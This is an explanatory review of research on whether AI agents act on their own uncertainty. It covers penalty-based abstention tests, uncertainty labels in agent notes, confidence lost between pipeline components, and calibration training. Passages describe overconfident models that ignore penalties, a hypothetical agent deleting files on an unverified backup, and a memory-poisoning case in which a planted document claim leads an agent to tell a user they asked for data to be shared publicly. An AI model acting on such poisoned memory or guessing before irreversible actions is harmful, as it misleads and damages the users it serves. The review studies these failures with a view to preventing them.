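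The task was close to impossible because the opponent transferred royal status at nearly random times. No method that Joshi tried reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces. The wrong guesses are therefore excusable, but they were still overconfident, because a calibrated model would have stated low probabilities throughout.

The captures were also largely unrelated to the model's stated beliefs. In a sample of 91 captures, Flash-Lite had listed the captured piece as a possible royal only 26% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. This doesn't make the moves irrational, since chess players capture pieces for many reasons. In one game, the model assigned a combined 90% probability to the royal piece being on one of two squares, captured a piece on a third for tactical reasons, and won because that piece was the royal one.

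### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the model knew about mistakes | When it gave its confidence | Whether its decisions followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A stated penalty | With its answer | Hardly at all at high penalties |
| Aggarwal | No stated penalty | With its decision | Decisions changed far more than confidence |
| Kumaran and colleagues | A general warning or a stated threshold | Before it could abstain | Yes, but loosely |
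| Barkan and colleagues | $1 for each failure, with feedback | Just before deciding, in the same reply | Yes |
| Kumaran | The answer would go to a user | Before it could withdraw | Yes, more than it followed the truth |

A model can rank its answers sensibly by confidence and still use the wrong threshold for answering. Suppose it answers whenever it is more than 40% sure, whatever the penalty for being wrong. Its confidence then predicts exactly when it will abstain, the kind of relationship Kumaran and colleagues found. But if the penalty is 10 points, answers given at 60% confidence lose an average of 3.4 points each (0.6 − 0.4 × 10), the kind of loss RiskEval measures. Such an agent would be equally willing to delete temporary files and someone's thesis if it were 90% sure that a backup existed.

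Two of the studies tested Gemini 3 Flash. In RiskEval, it kept answering difficult questions even when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. In Kumaran's experiment, it withdrew its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Because the model was the same, the difference can't come from its age or ability and must come from what the researchers asked it to do.

One difference between the studies is how they conveyed the seriousness of a mistake. Kumaran and colleagues told models the threshold itself, and the models moved in the right direction. Wang and colleagues gave a penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. None of these studies tested the same models separately with a penalty and the equivalent threshold, which would show whether the arithmetic is the obstacle. In ordinary work, an agent usually gets neither number and has to judge from the situation how serious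 a mistake would be.

The choice of confidence measure matters less for RiskEval than for the positive results. Wang and colleagues used stated confidence, and they accept that the models' decisions may have followed some internal signal more closely. But the models made so many mistakes on Humanity's Last Exam that any well-calibrated signal would have favoured declining most questions when penalties were high. Either the models ignored their internal confidence or it was also far too high. In the positive results, agreement between stated confidence and action proves little if both reflect the same readiness to commit.

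The type of task probably matters too. In the multiple-choice experiments, a model could abstain by choosing an extra numbered option, and in the contract experiment it decided before doing any work. In RiskEval, the prompt asked for an answer, and a model that had worked one out had to discard it to abstain. An agent in the middle of a long task is closer to the RiskEval case. It has usually taken many steps towards an action by the time it should stop, and it hasn't been given a list of options that includes doing nothing.

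Results from newer models don't settle whether agents act on their doubt. GPT-4o and Gemma 3, which acted on their confidence, are older than most of the models that ignored penalties in RiskEval. Aggarwal tested the most recent models in these confidence experiments, and they ranged from never committing to almost always committing. None of the studies covers the frontier models released in November 2026.

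Several results suggest that a model acts on its doubt more when it has just put the doubt into words. Aggarwal's models mostly declined once they had classified a question as unknowable, and contract decisions closely followed an estimate written on the same line. In the maze, a single added sentence often changed the next move. RiskEval, by contrast, asked for the answer before the confidence. Writing the doubt down can't be essential, because GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence even though it could reply only with a single digit. It also helps less when the agent doesn't know what the words imply for its next step. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, beliefs written into the prompt changed the models' actions but didn't reliably improve them.

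## Whether written uncertainty labels improve action

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the report, later found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant probabilities from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", Kent proposed fixed meanings for such words. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a stated margin.

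An AI agent that writes notes for later use, or passes results to another agent, has a similar problem. An uncertainty label marks how certain a claim in those notes or messages is, or where it came from. A label can carry several kinds of information, as in these examples for the claim that a backup exists.

| What the label carries | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 60% | Compare it with the threshold for acting |
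| A word | Probable | Do the same, roughly |
| A source | The copy command showed no error | Judge how far to trust the claim |
| A date | Copied at 14:10 | Notice that later events may have changed things |
| Alternatives | The disk may have filled up partway | Know what to check for |

Words are the least precise of these labels. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean any probability from 17% to 89%. The meaning also changes with the subject. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if the two are equally common.

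### Seven labels for an agent's beliefs

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) divided an agent into two small language models. The belief model keeps a list of short claims about the agent's surroundings, each with an uncertainty label. The policy model chooses actions based on the goal, the latest observation and this list. It isn't given the history, so the list serves as its belief state.

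| Label | When the belief model should use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent observed it this turn |
| Almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since |
| Probable | It follows from the goal or from a strong pattern |
| Possible | The agent hasn't looked, but has some reason to think so |
| Unlikely | The agent has looked nearby and found no support for it |
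| Doubtful | Some evidence contradicts it |
| Unknown | There is no evidence |

These definitions describe the evidence for a claim more than its probability. They also combine the two on one scale, while the IPCC reports them on separate scales. "Unknown" ranks below "doubtful", although having no evidence for a claim is not a reason to think it false.

After each action, the belief model writes a new list based on the goal, its old list and the new observation. In one text-based cooking game, the agent opened a door and the label for the south exit changed from "possible" to "confirmed", while the cookbook's location stayed "unknown".

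Singh and colleagues first taught the belief model the format using lists written by GPT-5.4 mini, then trained both models together by reinforcement learning. The policy model earned 1 for completing a game and 0 for failing. The belief model's reward was

format × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success) / 4

Format is a check that cancels the whole reward if the list is badly formed. Tracking measures whether the list keeps up with events:

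tracking = new facts recorded / all new facts × (1 − outdated claims / all claims)

If the list includes three of four new facts and one of its ten claims is out of date, tracking is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. Correctness is the share of checkable claims that are true, with half credit for a true claim that has the wrong label. A larger language model judges both. The belief model also receives a success reward when the agent then completes the game.

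Diversity rewards an even spread of labels across the scale. This discourages the model from marking everything "confirmed", but it also rewards an agent that has seen everything for expressing doubts it has no reason to have.

The models trained on one kind of text adventure, with at most four rooms and 15 turns, and then played three kinds for up to 100 turns. The table shows the average share of games they completed.

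| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE with seven labels | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Seven labels, with the belief model left out of the joint training | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| A plain summary, with the summariser left out of the joint training | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| No list: one model trained to act on the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |

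Agent-BRACE beat the model trained on the full history by 14.5 and 5.3 points, and its input stayed about the same length however long the game lasted. With Qwen3-4B, however, it completed only 69.0% of the cooking games, compared with 75.5% for the full-history model.

The second row is the best evidence about the labels themselves. Reducing seven labels to two lowered success by 4.5 points for one model and 14 for the other. Leaving the belief model out of the joint training lowered it by over 20 points for both. The plain summary did worst, but it differs from Agent-BRACE in training and structure as well as in having no labels. The ablations don't include a jointly trained list without labels, which would be a cleaner comparison.

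It is also unclear how accurate the labels had to be. When Singh and colleagues removed the tracking and correctness rewards for Qwen3-4B, average success fell by only four points, and success at cooking rose from 69% to 82%. Removing the diversity and format rewards as well cut the average to 60.8%. For that model, rewarding varied, well-formed lists seems to have mattered more than rewarding accurate ones.

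### A falling Brier score

Singh and colleagues also report that the labels became better calibrated during a game. They gave each label a probability, from 1 for "confirmed" to 0 for "unknown", and compared it with the larger model's verdict on whether the claim was true. The Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start to 0.28 by step 14.

Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by giving every claim a 50% chance, although the paper describes them as better. The scores are poor partly because "unknown" was counted as 0%, which treats a lack of evidence as certainty that the claim is false. Claims labelled "unknown" were true 68% of the time at early steps and 54% at late ones. It is also unclear what would make an entry such as "the cookbook's location is unknown" true or false.

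The average Brier score fell because the share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52% over the same steps, and at least 95% of those claims were true. If "confirmed" claims had a Brier score of about 0.05 throughout, the remaining claims must have averaged about 0.49 at the start and 0.53 at the end. So the agent was learning more about its surroundings, but its labels for unconfirmed claims were no better than before.

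The errors tended to be on the safe side, since the model's cautious labels usually understated how often the claims were true. An agent that makes this mistake will check again when it doesn't need to.

### Remembering and believing

A written record can help an agent just by reminding it what it has seen. To separate this benefit from the benefit of recording doubt, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, gave agents a program they could query during text-based household tasks and science experiments. In the memory version, an agent that asked where an egg was would learn only that it had not yet seen one. In the belief version, it would get a list of the places where the egg could still be, with a probability for each. The program started with equal probabilities for all possible places and updated them after each search.

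Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B consistently did better with the belief than with the memory alone. But the belief contained information that the memory lacked, because Kumar and colleagues built it from the game's own rules about where objects can start. In one task, without the belief, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used up all its moves searching the fridge, cupboards, drawers and other places for an egg that was in the bin. With the belief, Sonnet received a list of places where the game could have put an egg, and eventually found it.

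A second experiment better isolates the effect of the probabilities. Kumar and colleagues changed the household game so that each object was much more likely to start in some places than in others. One agent received a list of possible places with their probabilities, most likely first, while another received the same places in random order without probabilities. Both completed about the same number of tasks, but the agent with the probabilities finished sooner.

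In the experiment, the chance that an object starts in the k-th most likely place is proportional to 1/k^1.25. With ten places, the object has a 42% chance of starting in the most likely one. Searching in order of probability takes 2.9 looks on average, compared with 5.5 in random order. An agent needs only the ranking to search in that order, so the experiment can't show whether exact probabilities help more than the ranking alone.

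Knowing which option is more likely to be right isn't always enough to act well. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the two-door tiger problem from Kaelbling and colleagues, in which each growl indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earned 10 points, opening the tiger's door lost 100, and listening again lost 1. After a single growl, opening the door more likely to be safe therefore loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100).

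One version of the agent saw only the latest growl, and another also kept a written description of its beliefs. Both opened a door immediately in all 40 games and succeeded in 32 (80%), so the description did not change the results. A third version received an exact probability, calculated by a separate program, and usually listened again before choosing. It succeeded in 38 of 40 games (95%), but in a further run it succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%), so its advantage may be smaller than it first appeared.

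In both studies, a program calculated the probabilities from correct rules. The results show that agents can use accurate probabilities, but not that they can produce them on their own.

### How doubt disappears at a handoff

Agents often work in chains, with one component choosing a search query, another reading the results and a third writing the answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how uncertainty is lost when one component passes its output to the next. Suppose an agent choosing among three search queries could be in either of two states.

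| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agent | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query 1 |
| Uncertain agent | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query 1 |

The next component receives the same text in both cases, so any estimate it makes of whether the query is good, based on the query alone, must also be the same.

Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering, because an uncertain decision is presented as a settled one. One of their examples is a question about where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the component that reads the search results passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the component that writes the answer receives no sign that the question was ambiguous.

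### Scores, explanations and internal vectors

The obvious remedy is to pass on the uncertainty with the result, as a score, a written explanation, or vectors (lists of numbers) taken from the model's internal activations. Shi and colleagues compared these three forms using Qwen-1.5B, a small model that answered questions using web search. They ran each question 20 times and counted the model as uncertain if its answers varied widely in meaning. They then tested how well a second component could identify the uncertain answers from what the model passed on.

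Vectors did best, with an AUROC of 0.874, followed by a written description of the uncertainty (0.785), a score (0.667) and the answer alone (0.618). This is weaker evidence against scores than it seems, because the researchers defined uncertainty by a threshold on a single number, which a score could in principle have conveyed perfectly. The score they passed on was evidently a poor estimate. The test also measures whether the second component can detect uncertainty, not whether it then acts better.

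*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing action. The first component passes on several candidate answers, each with a probability and a vector. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network updates the probabilities:

new weight ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability from the new evidence] × e^ρ

Here α controls how much to rely on the new evidence, and ρ raises or lowers each candidate separately. The network can use the vectors to set both α and ρ.

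In one recorded example, the first component gave a 92% probability to answer D on a statistics question and 5% to B, the correct answer. B rose to 77% after another component worked through the problem, and to 87% after a check. If the first component had passed on only "D", there would have been no record that B was a candidate.

The researchers compared handoffs on four sets of questions to find out what the vectors add. The table shows how many answers were correct after Qwen3-8B's new evidence came in.

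| What the first component passed on | BoolQ (1,000) | StrategyQA (480) | MMLU mathematics (314) | HotpotQA (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component's own answers, before new evidence | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Probabilities | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
| A text summary of the evidence | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Probabilities and vectors (LProp) | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

Text achieved 83% of LProp's total improvement, but it summarized the first component's private evidence, so some of its benefit may come from passing on more facts rather than doubt. The result for probabilities also depends on which network receives them. A different network, nearly the same size as LProp's, got 819 BoolQ questions right when given probabilities and the new evidence but no vectors.

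Once trained, LProp takes little compute to run. It used 61% fewer tokens on average than AUQ, an earlier method that stores written confidence and explanations in memory and makes the model reconsider before acting. But an operator needs access to the model's internal activations, which rules out models available only through a company's interface, and has to refit the networks for each new model. A written label works with any model that reads text, and a person can check it, whereas nobody can read LProp's vectors to find out what the agent was unsure of.

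### Memory that keeps its sources

Many agents store notes for weeks or months, and some newer memory systems attach a source to each one. In Zhu and Wu's (2026) *Agent Zero Memory*, every item includes its source (such as a document, a conversation or an inference), its creation time and a pointer to the original evidence. An answer comes with a confidence score and may cite only items that the agent opened. If the agent can't support an answer with such items, it is supposed to decline.

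The system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two tests of recall over long conversations, beating the best earlier systems by about one point on each. These scores don't isolate the effect of the source labels, because the system also organises and searches its memory differently from its rivals. Zhu and Wu's comparison of searching by meaning with searching by exact words doesn't test the labels either. Neither benchmark measures whether an agent acts more carefully on a doubtful memory.

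In the LProp comparison, Shi and colleagues found that AUQ's stored confidence was poor at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.70 for Qwen3-8B. With Mistral-7B, it was worse than chance on three of the four question sets. On those three, an agent that trusted the labels would have checked wrong answers less often than right ones.

A source label can be accurate and still mislead. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that reads a document containing a planted claim that its user prefers to share data publicly. A routine summary copies the claim into the user's profile, and weeks later the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." By then, the recorded source may be the agent's own memory. If several summaries repeat the claim, they can also look like independent confirmation. He and Yu therefore count two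 records as independent only if they trace back to entirely separate original sources.

The researchers wrote 24 test cases, 19 of which contained a claim the agent should not state as fact. A rule that checked only for a source tag let 18 of the 19 through. Their fuller system also checked what kind of evidence each claim rested on, whether it was still current and who was allowed to see it. It let none through and kept all five legitimate claims. The cases test the logic of the rules without a language model, so they don't show how well a model would fill in the labels.

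*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, makes a related distinction between what influenced an action and what supports it. A false memory can cause a deletion but doesn't support it, so a complete log of what the agent read doesn't show that its decision was justified. None of the benchmarks catalogued in the survey tests the whole chain from original source to final action.

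### Labels that models write badly or ignore

Most agents would have to write their own labels, and they may do it badly. Ulmer and colleagues examined five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases the models' confident and hedging phrases perfectly matched whether their answers were correct, but in others the models sounded more confident when they were wrong. A bad label can be worse than none because a reader who trusts it may skip a check.

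A good label is also useless if the agent ignores it. The models in RiskEval ignored the confidence they had just stated. Agent-BRACE avoids this problem by training the policy model to act on the list. An ordinary agent has not been trained to act on a word like "probable" in its notes, and GPT-4o's behaviour in the tiger game suggests that a belief written in prose may not affect the agent's choice at all.

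### A note rewritten three times

Labels can also disappear when an agent rewrites its notes. Suppose the agent from the backup example has copied some files and seen no error, but has not compared the copies with the originals, and that a sound backup exists in 60% of such cases. The software then summarises the agent's notes three times.

| Version | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
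| Original | Copied files to backup disk, no error shown, copies not compared | Backup exists: probable (60%). Copied at 14:10, no error shown, not compared |
| First rewrite | Copied files to backup disk without errors | Backup exists: probable (60%). Copied at 14:10, not compared |
| Second rewrite | Files backed up successfully | Backup exists: probable (60%). Not compared |
| Third rewrite | Backup completed | Backup exists: probable (60%). Not compared |

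Each line on the left is a reasonable paraphrase of the one above it, but together they change the absence of an error message into a claim that the backup is complete. An agent that takes the last line as fact will delete the originals, which has an expected value of −19.4 points if there is a 60% chance that the backup is complete. If the agent also sees the uncertainty label, it will check first, which is worth 0.1 points.

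The label doesn't have to be precise to prevent this. Checking is the best choice between 50% and 99%, so a reader who takes "probable" to mean 55% and one who takes it to mean 90% will both check. Even "possible", with its range of 17% to 89%, would never justify deleting the files without a check.

However, the label has to survive all three rewrites. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each one, it survives all three only 51% of the time, and the agent's expected result is −9.4 points. Even at 99% per rewrite, the expected result is about −0.5, so the agent would do better to leave the files alone. Relying on the label is worthwhile only if its chance of surviving each rewrite is above 99.8%.

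A safer convention is to treat any note without a label as unverified. If a label is lost, the agent then checks instead of deleting.

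## Whether training can tie action to doubt

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For a question with a checkable answer, the reward is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This favours guessing, because a wrong answer earns the same reward as no answer. It also doesn't encourage the model to report its doubts, because its stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

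In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in this way on HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the questions, so uncertainty was often warranted. Training raised the model's accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, which is what a model gets if it gives every answer 100% confidence and is wrong 37% of the time.

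### Adding a reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to add a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring probabilities that gives the best expected score to someone who reports the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

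p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

An honest model's expected reward is p², so it also gains by finding a better answer. The Brier penalty alone would not have this effect. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would receive an average penalty of 0.24. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, the deliberate error would again score higher, even with the reward for correctness, because it would receive 0 while the honest attempt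 would average −0.07.

The table compares the two kinds of training. It also includes a separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for correctness.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy, AUROC, ECE | Six other question sets: accuracy, AUROC, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7%, 0.54, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.54, 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0%, 0.50, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.50, 0.46 |
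| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0%, 0.66, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.58, 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and honest confidence | 62.1%, 0.69, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.68, 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by only about one point. On unfamiliar questions it roughly halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. When the model trained for correctness was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

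Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show how this reward relates to the threshold rule. Suppose a user sees an answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold, and each threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The model's average score, suitably scaled, then equals the Brier-based reward. Training with this reward therefore prepares a model for every penalty at once, provided that someone or something compares its confidence with the threshold. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* (2026) extends the result by proving that a developer can weight some thresholds more than others without giving the model a reason to misreport its confidence.

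Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, its confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the same model trained only for correctness and 0.71 for GPT-5. Some of this ability carried over to the factual questions of SimpleQA, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But the model answered only 6% of those questions correctly, and its confidence was still far too high, with a calibration error of 0.46.

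A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the same Brier-based reward but also draws on the confidence that a model expresses while it is reasoning.

### Training a model to state its doubt

These methods produce a number, but most users read sentences. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to choose hedging words that match how consistently they answer. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often the other answers contradicted each one. They then added a matching phrase to each answer, such as "possible" if about half the others agreed or "certain" if nearly all did, and fine-tuned the model on its own edited answers.

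Before training, the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 answered without hedging that Bruce Beresford directed *Two of Us*. After training, it answered that Bryan Elsley was "unlikely" to be the director. The second answer sounds odd, but it shows the user that the model is guessing.

The researchers scored faithfulness on a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's consistency and 1 means a perfect match. Training raised OLMo's score from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

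The training data came entirely from the model's own answers, so it couldn't teach the model which of them were true. If the model made the same mistake in all ten samples, the method labelled that mistake "certain". The training was also designed to change only the wording of the answers. An agent trained this way might correctly write that a backup "possibly" exists and then delete the originals, because it has learned to describe its doubt but not to act on it. Yona and colleagues treat telling users about uncertainty as part of the same ability as using it to decide when to search and which information to trust.

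### Training a model to hold back

The simplest way to train a model to act on its doubt is to reward a correct answer, penalise a wrong one and give nothing for abstaining. If the penalty is fixed, however, the model learns only one confidence threshold for answering, whatever the stakes.

Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model to handle every threshold by stating a different one in each prompt and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even when wrong answers had no penalty.

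*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct and half are wrong.

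| Confidence target in the prompt | Reward for a correct or wrong answer | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| 90% | +1 or −9 | +5 or −5 | +1 or −1 |

The penalty is nine times as large in the second row, but the division removes the difference, so the model gets the same feedback in both cases. Only groups with correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve any of the difference, and these groups were rare.

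He and colleagues dropped the division. The penalties for wrong answers at high targets were then so large that they could dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the rewards and penalties at those targets. Scaling both by the same factor doesn't change when it is best to answer.

As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is the right direction, but accuracy was still about nine points below the 90% target.

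Performance was poor on obscure facts, which the averages do not show. On a version of SimpleQA, a larger model with 30 billion parameters could answer only 8% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was, on average, 37 points below the target. Its average score was below zero, so it would have done better declining every question. The training had taught it to use the target, but not to recognise most of its errors on these questions.

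It is also unclear whether the decision needs to be part of the training. He and colleagues compared their method, which trains the decision directly, with Damani and colleagues' reward plus a separate rule that discarded answers below the target. Direct training met the targets more closely at both model sizes. It also gave the larger model a better overall score, but the smaller model scored better overall with the separate rule.

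*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the error rate a user will tolerate instead of a confidence target. It pools the model's answers to many questions and finds the confidence threshold that accepts the most answers without exceeding that error rate. It then rewards correct answers above the threshold and wrong ones below it, and penalises the reverse. This trains the model to separate its right and wrong answers at the threshold where the user decides whether to accept them.

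In all these experiments, a model can only answer or abstain, but an agent can often check first. In the backup example, an agent that has learned only when to delete and when to hold back would leave the files alone if it were 90% sure. That is safe, but checking would be worth 0.4 points more.

### Learning to predict failure

An agent has to judge whether it will complete a whole task, as well as whether single answers are right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its chance of completing the task at every step. The reward used the Brier score to compare each forecast with the final outcome. High confidence at a correct-looking step therefore earned nothing if the task later failed.

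Hathidara first trained the model on recordings of ALFWorld's household chores, TextWorld's text adventures and WebShop's simulated shopping. The model's forecasts became much better at separating successful runs from failed ones. But successful runs tend to end early, so the step number alone is a good predictor. The table shows how well a forecast based only on step number and output length does, and how much of the trained agent's AUROC remained after Hathidara removed the influence of both.

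| Environment | Agent before training | Agent after training | Step number and length only | Trained agent, with their influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The simple forecast beat the trained agent on two of the three benchmarks. But the agent had still learned something that the step number couldn't provide, especially on WebShop.

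The choice of scoring rule mattered little for this ranking. On WebShop, six confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training without one gave 0.56. Some of the six weren't proper scoring rules, and one depended only on the order of the agent's forecasts, so this result shows that the agent learned to rank its chances, but not that it learned to state them honestly.

In a second experiment, the agent trained while playing ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of its steps belonged to successful runs.

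Better evidence comes from the first three steps, where the step number is almost no help in predicting success. The 10% of these steps with the highest confidence led to success 49% of the time before training and between 56% and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with about 20% for all attempts.

The improvement could have come from recognising that a task is hard or from noticing that a particular attempt is going badly. Hathidara separated these abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of difficulty. The ALFWorld agent showed no detectable improvement in this analysis, though each comparison covered at most 13 tasks and could have missed a modest improvement. In TextWorld, the agent became slightly better at telling successful attempts from failed ones over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

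Such an agent could help an operator decide which tasks to hand to a person. It would be much less useful for noticing that a copy command had silently failed during a task it normally completes. The training also rewarded the agent for predicting failure but not for stopping when it expected to fail.

### Dice, coins and share prices

Aggarwal trained a model directly on the decision to predict or decline. The frontier models in the experiment on unpredictable questions had made predictions in 54.0% of cases when shown a full panel of indicators. Aggarwal fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half the unanswerable cases included an impressive but useless panel. Aggarwal paired these with cases where the panel settled the question, so that the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

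The trained model made no predictions on the original 40 share-price cases, with or without a panel. It still answered every matched question that the data could settle. But when it saw only two past prices, it asked for a web search in 27 of the 40 cases, even though a search couldn't reveal a future price. A further round of training on pairs of good and bad responses reduced this to one case.

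The effect carried over to cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Aggarwal subtracted the share of answerable questions that the model declined from the share of unanswerable ones it declined. Over six training runs, the difference was between 62 and 100 percentage points in every subject. Twenty-four of the training cases were about sport, but removing them barely changed the result for sport.

A model could get the same scores by declining every question about the future. To test whether the model was doing this, Aggarwal wrote answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unanswerable ones about the present, such as what a covered die shows. The model declined all of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones.

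It did much worse with a response format that called only for a decision and a probability. None of the 288 responses in the main run contained reasoning. The difference in that run fell to 54 points for cryptocurrency, 4 for sport and −8 for weather. Another run scored zero in all three subjects, while a third remained above 80. The models mostly requested useless searches instead of making predictions. But when Aggarwal repeated the training without the sport cases, two of the four models chose to answer every cryptocurrency and weather question in this format, and one of them gave a real probability each time.

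Aggarwal concludes that the trained behaviour holds when the format allows reasoning. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 89% to between 46% and 78% without reasoning, which supports this conclusion. However, the format for the share-price cases asked for one sentence of reasoning after the decision, so the reasoning can't have guided the choice. The bare format also differed more from the training examples and was used with different questions. Either difference could explain part of the failure.

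The training also damaged the models' stated confidence. Its examples contained only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no. In the bare format, the models were 84% confident on average in their answers to answerable questions, but only 57% of those answers were correct. An agent can learn to hold back in the right cases while its stated confidence becomes less trustworthy. The opposite happened to the models that learned only to state their doubt.

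### What the developers ask for

Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The company wants Claude to be helpful and honest while avoiding unsafe actions, and it counts being calibrated as part of honesty, as the blogger thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Anthropic also wants Claude to use judgment in real decisions, including when Claude is morally uncertain.

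The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is more relevant to the deleted inbox. It tells the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". To limit the harm from mistakes, it recommends controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. An agent about to delete files that it can't restore would have to weigh its freedom to fill in details against the duty to control side effects.

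These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, and outsiders can use them to criticise a model that deletes files on a guess, but they aren't evidence that a model will behave as intended. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 come from the same developer, yet in Aggarwal's tests on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Opus made predictions in most of the unanswerable cases with the fullest panel, while Haiku made none.

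The wording also leaves room for disagreement about what counts as compliance. Two OpenAI models made a prediction in all of those cases. A model that tells a client there is a 53% chance of a price rise has expressed uncertainty, as the Model Spec asks, but arguably it should have declined to answer. Likewise, "as appropriate" leaves it unclear whether an agent that is 90% sure a backup exists should ask before deleting the originals.

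## Whether rules outside the model do better

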